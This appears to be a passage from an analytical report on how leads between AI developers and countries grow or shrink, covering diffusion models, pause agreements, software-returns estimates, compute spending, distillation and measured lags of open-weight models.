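Gan describes the lag and the catch-up time as scenario inputs, and the other figures follow from them and from the model's assumptions, so none of these numbers is a measurement. The diffusion share is also sensitive to the lag, which the AI Futures Project put at four to eight months. With a catch-up time of 12 months and constant speeds, 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from the leader if the lag is four months, and 58 percent if it is eight.

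When the follower depends this much on the leader, the leader can slow down a lot without being overtaken. At full speed it uses half of its computing power to improve its models, but in Gan's scenario about 0.86 percent is enough to stay ahead. Research speed rises only with the square root of computing power, so running at 13 percent of full speed takes less than 2 percent of the full-speed amount. In a simulation where the leader used 0.5 percent, the follower overtook it after about 20 months. A leader near the minimum would also have almost no catch-up time left, so it could not pause further without risking being overtaken.

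Gan then supposes that both powers agree to stop improving their models. The gap between the models stays constant, but both powers' stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a follower that secretly restarted would catch up, and the less time the leader would have to respond. The follower would need 12 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

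Gan estimates when such an agreement would collapse by assigning each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 1 for an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the race resumes. A country therefore gains nothing by cheating if the chance of detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or 32 percent. Achieving that chance takes more monitoring when there is less time to respond. The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months 18.9 months into the pause, and from then on the monitoring costs each country more than it gains by avoiding a race. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this point to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

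Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Gan also assumes that a country loses its strategic position when its rival passes it. In one simulation, the leader waits out a 36-month pause while the follower secretly advances. The follower takes the lead but then has nobody to copy, and the original leader still reaches the final milestone first, at about month 40. So the secret advance is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to gain a lasting advantage.

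The most important result for judging a lead is that two followers with the same lag can take very different amounts of time to catch up. In Gan's scenario, a follower that is six months behind and mostly copies needs 12 months. One that is also six months behind but copies nothing and has as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months. A leader considering a pause should therefore worry more about a rival's own research capacity than about how far behind the rival is.

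### What sets the diffusion rate

Economists modelled learning as proportional to the gap long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, Nelson and Phelps (1966) proposed that educated people adopt new methods sooner. Their evidence came from American farmers. Those with more schooling could judge the information in farm journals for themselves, while those with less sensibly waited to see whether a method worked for others. Nelson and Phelps accepted that family background might explain part of this pattern, since progressive and prosperous farming families could also afford more education.

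In the second of their two models, the best available technology T grows at a constant rate λ. The technology in use, A, rises by Φ(T − A) a year, where Φ is larger when managers have more education. This is the gap equation for a follower that does no research of its own. In the long run A also grows at rate λ, so λA = Φ(T − A), and the gap relative to A settles at λ/Φ, which is zero only if T stops growing. If λ is 2 percent a year and Φ is 4 percent, T stays 50 percent above A. If Φ is 8 percent, T stays 25 percent above A.

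Economists now call a follower's ability to use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Because δ depends on this capacity as well as on how much the leader reveals, two followers can gain very different amounts from the same published paper. A leader can control what it publishes, but it has little control over its rivals' absorptive capacity, which depends partly on their engineering schools.

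*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1997) models followers that grow faster than leaders because, over some range, copying an idea is cheaper than discovering one. Copying costs tend to rise as followers get closer to the leaders, perhaps because they copy the easiest ideas first, and this slows their growth. In the long run, the leaders' discoveries set the growth rate of the whole world, much as the leader's speed sets the follower's in the gap equation.

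Learning from the leader also affects whether a head start in research compounds. *Hysteresis in the Trade Pattern*, by Grossman and Helpman, models two countries that may differ only in their past research experience. Suppose a researcher's output is proportional to the knowledge they can use, and the leader has 2 units of knowledge to the follower's 1. If knowledge stays within national borders, a researcher in the leading country produces twice as much. Research is more profitable there, so the country does more of it and its lead tends to grow.

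If knowledge crosses borders freely, researchers in both countries draw on the same stock, and past experience gives neither an advantage. Grossman and Helpman explained in their 1991 book *Innovation and Growth in the Global Economy* that each country's resources, such as its supply of skilled workers, then determine where research takes place. A temporary research subsidy can have a lasting effect only if knowledge stays within national borders, because it might then lift the follower's stock of knowledge above the leader's. In a later survey, Grossman and Helpman show that the reach of spillovers matters in a similar way when countries learn from production instead of research.

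A leader can lose its position even when little of its knowledge reaches followers. In 1993, Elise Brezis, Paul Krugman and Daniel Tsiddon described how this can happen when a new technology arrives. Suppose workers in the leading country each make 10 units a day with the old technology because of their long experience, and workers in the following country make 4. With the new technology, workers in either country make 6 units a day at first and 20 after years of practice. Producers in the leading country would lose output by switching, and they pay wages too high to absorb the loss. Producers in the following country gain at once, so they switch, learn and eventually overtake the leader.

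This kind of leapfrogging requires a large difference in wages and a new technology that is worse at first for experienced producers but much better in the end. Experience with the old technology must also be of little use with the new one. If it carries over, the leader can switch without falling behind. In the gap equation, leapfrogging is a jump in a, so a δ estimated from the old technology's history cannot be used to predict it.

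### How fast technologies have spread

Technologies have historically spread slowly between countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and finds that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Newer technologies spread faster.

Comin and Mestieri used the shape of each country's usage curve to separate when a technology arrived from how intensively it was used. A late arrival moves the curve sideways, and lighter use moves it down. Poor countries have been catching up on arrival dates but falling further behind on intensity of use. The average adoption lag was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanised spinning to 6 for the internet. For each year later that a technology was invented, the lag was about 1.1 percent shorter in non-Western countries and 0.8 percent shorter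 in Western ones.

Non-Western countries used the average technology about 47 percent as intensively as Western countries, and the figure was roughly 0.5 percent lower for each year later that a technology was invented. An analyst therefore needs separate estimates of δ for knowing how to use a technology and for using it widely. Wide use often depends on income, electricity and roads, which a follower can't get by copying the leader's designs.

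These lags run from the date of invention, so they include years in which hardly anyone used the technology. An analyst has to subtract the leader's lag from the follower's to find how far behind the follower was. Comin and Mestieri could use only 65 percent of their estimates, because the others were imprecise or implied that a country had adopted a technology well before its invention.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended these results to newer technologies in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a study for the World Intellectual Property Organization. They estimated an average lag of 41 years across 31 technologies, but only 7 years for 3G mobile networks and 2 for 4G. The type of technology alone explained 58 percent of the variation in lags, compared with 28 percent for the country alone. Someone who needs a rough δ for a new technology should therefore probably look first at similar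 technologies, then at the follower's general record.

Developing countries used the average technology 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies did, but they used 4G 135 percent as intensively. Fink and colleagues take this as a sign that digital technologies may narrow the gap in use. The evidence is weak, partly because it comes from only three generations of mobile networks. The data also count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they use it. Coverage can't exceed the whole population, so poorer countries were bound to draw closer once richer ones neared that limit.

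*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) reports the historical figure closest to δ. Within a typical technology, differences between countries shrank by an average of 4 percent a year, a half-life of about 17 years. Convergence was three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Countries' rankings were also very similar across technologies, which is consistent with absorptive capacity being a general trait.

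Gan's δ of 10.6 percent a month is about thirty times the historical average. The number could still be right, because a few well-funded AI developers can learn from one another much faster than whole economies can install telephones. But the cross-country record offers little support for it, so anyone who uses it needs evidence from AI itself.

Firms in the same country share laws, infrastructure and a labour market, so knowledge should pass between them more easily than between firms in different countries. In *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?* (2023), Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates argue that this flow has slowed in the United States. Since about 1980, American markets have become more concentrated, fewer new firms have entered, and the most productive firms have pulled further ahead of the rest. Akcigit and Ates built a model in which followers innovate and sometimes copy the leader,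 then compared four possible causes of these changes: lower corporate taxes, larger research subsidies, higher costs of entry and slower diffusion of knowledge. Slower diffusion accounted for the largest share.

Akcigit and Ates infer the rate of copying from its effects on profits, entry and productivity, so another cause with similar effects could be mistaken for slower diffusion. They also found that patents had become more concentrated among the firms that already held the most. This fits their explanation, but large firms doing more research could equally have caused it.

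### Slowing diffusion and what it costs

A leader can lower δ by publishing less, protecting its computer systems, limiting what outsiders can learn from its products and making it harder for staff to take knowledge to rivals. Governments can help with counter-espionage and controls on what companies share abroad. In an essay about what American and Chinese AI could look like in 2028, the AI developer Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies already have the advantage and mainly need to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Anthropic would benefit commercially if Chinese developers fell behind.

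By contrast, restrictions on chips mostly reduce the follower's own research. In Gan's scenario, halving δ lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity lengthens it to 13.3 months. Gan doesn't include the cost of any of these measures, so we can't tell from these figures which is the best value.

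Secrecy may slow the leader's own research. Staff who can't discuss their work may repeat one another's mistakes, and scientists who want to publish may leave. In the running example, suppose secrecy cuts δ by 20 percent. The resting gap shrinks if secrecy also slows the leader by more than 13 percent, the catch-up time if the slowdown exceeds 20 percent, and the calendar lag if it exceeds 29 percent. A leader that wants room to pause can therefore accept a larger slowdown from secrecy than one that wants the largest possible gap.

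The full benefit also takes time. If the leader halves δ to 0.05 without slowing its own progress, the catch-up time rises immediately from 11 months to about 14. It eventually reaches 22 months as the gap grows from 1 unit to 2, but only half of that growth happens in the first 14 months. A leader that starts protecting its secrets shortly before it wants to pause will get little more than the immediate gain.

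Society may pay a further cost. In Akcigit and Ates's model, slower diffusion leaves fewer industries with evenly matched firms, which invest the most.

Finally, a follower that can no longer copy may do more research of its own. If halving δ led the follower to double its own research speed from 0.05 to 0.10, the gap would settle at 1 unit, the same as before. But if the leader then halted, the follower would catch up in about 8 months instead of 11.

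## Estimate what could widen a lead in AI

A follower that copies well can stay close only if the leader's advantages don't grow too quickly. In AI, a leader might gain from AI that speeds up research, from revenue that pays for more computing power, and from the data its users provide. It must also be willing to invest in its next model even when that reduces profits from its current one. Researchers have studied AI-driven research most closely, and some of their estimates still imply that a lead would compound while others imply that it wouldn't.

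### Software returns and the growth exponent

AI developers make progress by using more computing power and by improving their software, which here means everything except the chips, including algorithms and training data. If AI does the research, better software means more AI researchers, which can improve the software further. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last.

Let A be the level of software and E the research effort. A standard model gives the percentage growth rate of software as

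(1/A)·dA/dt = E^λ·A^(−β)

where λ measures how much extra researchers speed up progress, and β measures how fast new improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this and multiplying both sides by A gives

dA/dt = k^λ·A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the earlier growth law with a = k^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when r = λ/β is above 1. The ratio r, called software returns, is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input.

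In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and the mathematical model reaches a singularity after eight months. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7 in the second. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but in the second the number of papers less than doubles each time.

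The value of r also determines how much computing power a follower needs to make up for worse software. Suppose the leader's software is twice as good, both competitors have fully automated their research, and neither learns from the other. Each competitor's k is proportional to the computing power it uses to run AI researchers. When p is above 1, the competitor with the higher percentage growth rate at the start wins, so the follower overtakes if it has more than 2^(1 − 1/r) times the leader's computing power. This means 12 percent more if r is 1.2, 41 percent more if r is 2 and 68 percent more if r is 4. If r is 1 or less, any lasting advantage in computing power eventually lets the follower overtake. Better software therefore gives a leader little protection against a rival with more chips unless r is well above 1.

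### Estimates of software returns

Researchers usually estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of researchers grew. Eth and Davidson report central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and 0.8 for computer chess. They raised their overall estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for new abilities and for improvements after a model's initial training. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the stock of chips stops growing, because past progress may have depended on having more chips for experiments.

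The follow-up, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. In the simulations, full automation first makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. Progress then speeds up or slows down depending on r, which falls as software approaches its physical limits. The simulations give about a 60 percent chance that more than three years of progress at the recent pace would happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance for more than ten years. The estimate of the distance to the limits is mostly guesswork, and Forethought puts little faith in the specific numbers.

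If progress triples in speed, a three-month lead equals nine months of progress at today's pace. This initial speed-up can make a short lead more valuable for a while, even if r is below 1.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three fields of AI research. The estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so p is 1.39 and each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before. With an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster in about 17 months.

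A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Researchers often duplicate one another's work, so most models assume that λ is 1 or less. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. The ranges for two of the three fields also include values of r below 1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating more AI researchers as equivalent to better ones, since no number of first-year students could replace a star researcher. In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough and also needs less and less computing power for the tasks it can already do. Each condition has its own version of r. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for efficiency,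 so efficiency is the likely bottleneck.

| Source | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, fixed stock of chips | none given | 0.5 to 2 |
| Forethought, follow-up | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Chan and colleagues, three fields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Tadepalli, efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.5 |

These estimates share much of their data and the same basic model, so they are not independent. Both of Tadepalli's conditions held in 49 percent of his simulations, but he warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The follow-up's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is reasonable for a forecast because it covers nearly all the other estimates. If λ is 1, the follow-up's median of 1.2 gives a p of about 1.17.

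Better data on how fast efficiency improves would narrow this range most. Tadepalli calculates that knowing this rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than everything else in his model combined.

### What counts as software progress

A 2026 post in Epoch AI's newsletter shows how uncertain that rate is. Its best guess is that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls tenfold each year, with an 80 percent range of twofold to fiftyfold. Earlier estimates of r often assumed a threefold fall. A tenfold fall would raise r, but the post also questions how much of the improvement came from research.

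GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. If software efficiency grew tenfold a year, it rose about a millionfold between them. Better training data may explain much of that gain. Another explanation is that a few old inventions work better at larger scale. In one set of experiments, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as its predecessor in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A developer that only made its training runs bigger would therefore seem to be improving its software.

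Tadepalli estimates that research staff at leading developers grew about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency gives an r of about 2.7, and a threefold gain gives 1.3. In the experiments that allowed for scale, the yearly gain was 2.2-fold, which gives 0.9. So r can be above or below 1 depending on what is counted as software progress. The post's author came to think an intelligence explosion less likely, but did not rule it out.

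A shortage of computing power for experiments could also stop the feedback. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. Researchers substitute well for chips in their main model, but hardly at all in an alternative model where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. In that case, adding AI researchers would achieve little without more computing power.

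Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and that developers can learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Chan and colleagues point out that the same software also makes the largest training runs more efficient, so if experiments have to keep pace with those runs, a fixed stock of chips still allows no more experiments than before. Nobody outside the companies knows how large experiments need to be, and data on which small-scale results held up at full scale would help settle the question.

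### What AI developers have observed

AI already does a lot of research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of AI agents' time for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Each researcher also ran more experiments on average than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, though they had more chips as well. People still had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise in line with these figures.

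Anthropic and its critics disagree about how much faster research gets when staff become more productive. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses a reported fourfold productivity gain from using one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain about ten times larger. Redwood thinks speeding up researchers' work fivefold would be enough, and it interprets a model by the AI Futures Project as implying that a speed-up of about eightfold would be needed.

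If the pace of progress rises as a constant power of productivity, a true fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by about 30 percent on Anthropic's view, 60 percent in the AI Futures Project's model and 80 percent on Redwood's view. Redwood also doubts that the gain was fourfold. Surveys of staff can't settle this, because people may save time on tasks that weren't holding up the research.

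Google DeepMind's account of its AI progress seems to have changed within two months. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but its internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. The lab attributed one model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment. In late November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

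Both statements can be true. If r is 1.4 and software doubles every six months, research effort has to double about every eight months to maintain that pace. AI could supply most of the extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress faster. The October report is still better evidence about acceleration, because it is based on a measured trend, while the November statement came from an interview.

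Steady progress in 2026 doesn't show that r is below 1 either, because the feedback model describes full automation, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of DeepMind's code changes. Faster progress wouldn't prove that r is at least 1. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, when AI could do little research on its own.

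### Money and computing power

A leader with more revenue can buy more chips, train a better model and earn still more revenue. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). But the company made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing power, so its growth that quarter depended on outside money.

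Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company will need much more revenue or a lot of investors' money. The commitments could secure its supply of chips for years. But if demand is lower than expected, they could become a burden that a smaller rival doesn't have.

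It is hard to tell from these accounts whether Anthropic grows faster as it gets larger. Revenue grew by an implied average of about 84 percent a quarter in the two quarters before the second quarter, then by 144 percent in the second and 47 percent in the third. An analyst in the summer could have concluded that p was well above 1, but an estimate based only on the last two quarters would put it below 1. A shortage of chips, rather than the company's size, may have limited sales in the third quarter.

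On the usual measures, a model's capability rises by a roughly constant amount each time its effective computing power doubles. Effective computing power is the amount of computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. A developer that always has twice as much of it as a competitor therefore keeps a roughly constant lead in capability, which is easiest to express as time.

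Epoch AI's best guess for software progress is tenfold a year, and Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year. Together these raise effective computing power about 45-fold a year, so it doubles every 2.2 months. A leader that trains with twice the follower's computing power and equally good software is therefore about 2.2 months ahead. If software progress is between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, the lead would be 1.5 to 4 months.

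A company's total stock of chips doesn't reliably show how much computing power it puts into its best model. PodRocket quotes Epoch AI's estimates of each company's share of computing power, which were about 25 percent for Google, 11 percent each for OpenAI and Meta, and 6 percent for Anthropic. Google's fourfold advantage over Anthropic should give it a lead of three to eight months. Yet Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the previous trend. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that the model was larger than its predecessors, in which case the jump may be temporary. Anthropic may also have tuned the model to do well on the company's own tests.

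Extra computing power improves AI models more than it used to, because the Transformer's advantage over the older design grows with the size of the training run. In the experiments that Epoch AI describes, 30 times as much computing power achieved what would have taken about 120 times as much with the older design. But followers use Transformers too, so this makes extra chips more valuable to everyone without favouring the leader.

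Money keeps widening the lead only if the ratio of the leader's computing power to the follower's keeps growing. If the ratio grows by half each year, for example from 2 to 3, the lead grows by about one to two months a year. Figures for how much computing power each developer uses to train its best model would narrow this estimate, because total stocks also include the chips that serve customers.

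### Data from users

More users give a developer more questions, corrections and failures to learn from. If these improve the model and a better model attracts more users, the lead could compound. No public estimate separates this effect from the others, so the evidence for and against it is indirect.

The Epoch AI post suggests that better data may explain much of the recent progress in software. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028, which would make private data more valuable. In fields such as biology, progress may depend on slow or costly feedback from the real world. A developer with many customers in such a field could learn from results that its rivals never see.

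But developers can produce data without users. In mathematics and coding, a model can attempt a problem many times and learn from automatic checks of its answers, which requires chips but not users. OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated tasks for training. This suggests that conversations with users don't provide all the data they need, and a follower with enough money can buy similar data.

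The value of more users also depends on how common a task is. Suppose two developers want to know which of two kinds of answer people prefer. If the follower has a million ratings and the leader has two million, their margins of error are about 0.1 and 0.07 percentage points, so the leader's extra data adds almost nothing. If the task is so rare that the follower has 50 ratings and the leader has 100, the margins are about 14 and 10 points. Extra usage data is therefore more likely to keep helping with rare and specialised tasks than with everyday questions.

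User numbers alone have not decided which company has the best model. ChatGPT had close to a billion weekly users, according to Epoch AI's post, but Anthropic produced Mythos Preview with a smaller audience. The comparison is rough, because a programmer who corrects an AI agent all day may provide more useful data than thousands of people asking for recipes.

At the low end, usage data might add nothing to a lead. If a follower can buy equivalent data, the leader's advantage is at most the price of that data, probably a few billion dollars a year. Public evidence doesn't establish an upper limit for data that has no equivalent for sale. A developer could narrow the range by training one copy of a model with all its user data and another with half, then comparing them on common and rare tasks.

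### Whether leaders hold back

A leader with all these advantages might still delay its next product to protect the profits of its current one, as the disk drive makers did. AI developers show little sign of this replacement effect. The median researcher at OpenAI uses more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 over 250 working days. OpenAI could have tried to sell that computing power instead.

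Anthropic's spending commitments look more like an attempt to stay ahead than an attempt to protect existing profits, although it may need many of the chips they pay for just to serve customers. Google has more to lose, because chatbots can replace searches that carry its advertisements. It has still released four Gemini 4 models, according to The News International.

This is what Reinganum's model predicts when rivals are close behind. In the earlier example, if a rival would otherwise release the better product in six months on average, and the discount rate is 10 percent, the incumbent has 7.7 at stake and the entrant 5, so the incumbent's motive to invest is 54 percent stronger. If the new product would make the old one worthless, the incumbent has 11.5 at stake and the entrant 12, so the incumbent's motive is 4 percent weaker. The profits in the example are invented, but with a rival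 this close, the old product's profits would soon disappear anyway.

A developer may delay a release for safety reasons, so a delay is not good evidence of a replacement effect. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after a security incident. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because of signs that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. Computing power for models of that class fell by 59 percent the following week, but increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the fall. A leader that holds back its best model may therefore keep investing at almost the same rate by shifting resources to other models.

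An analyst could look for a replacement effect by comparing the share of revenue that leaders and followers spend on research, and how long each waits to release a finished model. The analyst would have to count safety delays separately. Companies rarely publish these figures, but if a leader began to wait longer as its lead grew, without giving a safety reason, that would suggest it was protecting its profits.

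## Estimate what narrows a lead in AI

The leading AI developers keep investing heavily, yet their followers have stayed within months of them. The lag is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can download their parameters (weights) and test them. Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models, while American companies make the strongest closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls.

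### How far behind followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first day a public closed model matched or beat its score on an index of many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

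The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. Because the model's score is fixed, the lag has grown by a day every day since and will keep growing until someone releases a better open model. Lags measured on release days therefore make followers look closer than they usually are. Release-day lags also show no clear trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Ergo 175.

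Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging over every day in a period. On its capabilities index, which also combines many tests, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind from January to May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. But Epoch AI counts a follower as level with an older model unless the older one is clearly better. It re-estimates both scores many times from random samples of the test results, and the follower has to score higher in only 5 percent of the re-estimates. Requiring the best estimate of the follower's score to be higher than the older model's would raise the lag from four months to six, a larger difference than the one-month increase between the two periods.

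Followers are further behind in some fields. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a version of the same index to cybersecurity. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

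Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a shorter lag in cybersecurity with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so by its measure followers have narrowed the lead. Barry's later figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the lead has widened again.

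Among the leaders, the gaps are smaller and less stable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's index, 5 points above the previous record, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Eight days later OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, listed the two together at the top. Eight days is too short to copy a model, so both companies must have been working towards that level at the same time. Which company leads also depends on the kind of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on their own benchmark but found it weak at software engineering.

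Earlier measurements show that extending a trend can mislead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) used Stanford's AI Index to report that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and argued that leads in AI don't last. At that pace the gap would have closed by the middle of 2025, but it didn't. Epoch AI found that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14.

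### How followers catch up

A follower benefits first from the falling cost of reaching a given level of capability. If that cost falls tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a developer that can afford only a tenth of what the leader spent can match the leader's model a year later. If the developer's computing power also grows as fast as that of the largest training runs, it needs only about seven months. In both cases it has to keep up with improvements in software, many of which it learns from others.

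**Publication** helps followers catch up even when it leaves out the details. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small team of academics that came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI announced o1, several developers built reasoning models within months. DeepSeek-R1 took perhaps a tenth of the computing power that o1 did, although the figure for o1 is a guess.

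A follower still needs time to test a new method and then perhaps three months to train a model with it, so it is hard to copy an unexpected advance in much less than three months. Leaders can also learn from what followers publish. DeepSeek, for example, has published several ways to save computing power. This exchange narrows the lead only to the extent that followers learn more from leaders than leaders learn from them.

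**Staff moves** spread knowledge that companies don't publish, but it isn't clear that these moves help followers overall. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as France's Mistral AI, while others have moved from universities to the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Nobody has estimated how many months of progress a company gains by hiring a researcher from a rival.

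**Distillation** means training one model on another's outputs. The follower sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. The follower can then skip some of the expensive trial and error the leader may have needed to learn how to produce those answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models.

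Some abilities are easier to distil than others. The table shows how models of different sizes, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored on a mathematics test and a graduate-level science test.

| Model | Active parameters | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97% | 72% |
| Large distilled model | 32 billion | 94% | 62% |
| Small distilled model | 1.5 billion | 84% | 34% |

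The small model kept most of the mathematical ability, but its science score was not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. A follower that looks close on mathematics tests may therefore be much further behind on work that needs broad knowledge.

Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the computing power a follower needs several times over, though the evidence is patchy. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If effective computing power doubles every 2.2 months, as estimated earlier, a tenfold disadvantage amounts to a lag of about 7.3 months. A threefold saving from distillation would reduce the lag to 3.8 months, and a sixfold saving, the upper limit in one of Epoch AI's examples, would reduce it to 1.6 months. The measured lags of three to seven months fit these figures fairly well, but this may be partly luck,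 since the tenfold ratio covers all spending on computing power, not just training the best models.

**Open weights** pass on a whole model at once. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro is 93 days behind on Raschka's measure, even if they have never trained a model. Open weights therefore limit how far behind a competitor can fall if it has enough chips to run them. But they reveal little about how to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases came with full information about its training data. Companies can also stop releasing weights. Meta argued for open models in 2024 and has since moved towards closed ones, while several Chinese companies moved towards open ones after DeepSeek-R1.

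**Customers** teach a follower little, but they can switch their spending from the leader to the follower. By July 2026, companies were switching to cheaper Chinese models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Those models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among hundreds of AI systems. The ranking exaggerates the shift, because most people who use Claude don't do so through OpenRouter. But it shows how weak lock-in is for OpenRouter's customers, who can send each task to a different supplier.

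Customers have little reason to pay for a more expensive model once a cheaper one does the job, and the savings can be large. In AISI's tests, tasks that both Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 reliably solved cost $15.17 each with Opus and $6.12 with GLM. Tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro reliably solved cost $12.50 each with Opus and $0.28 with DeepSeek.

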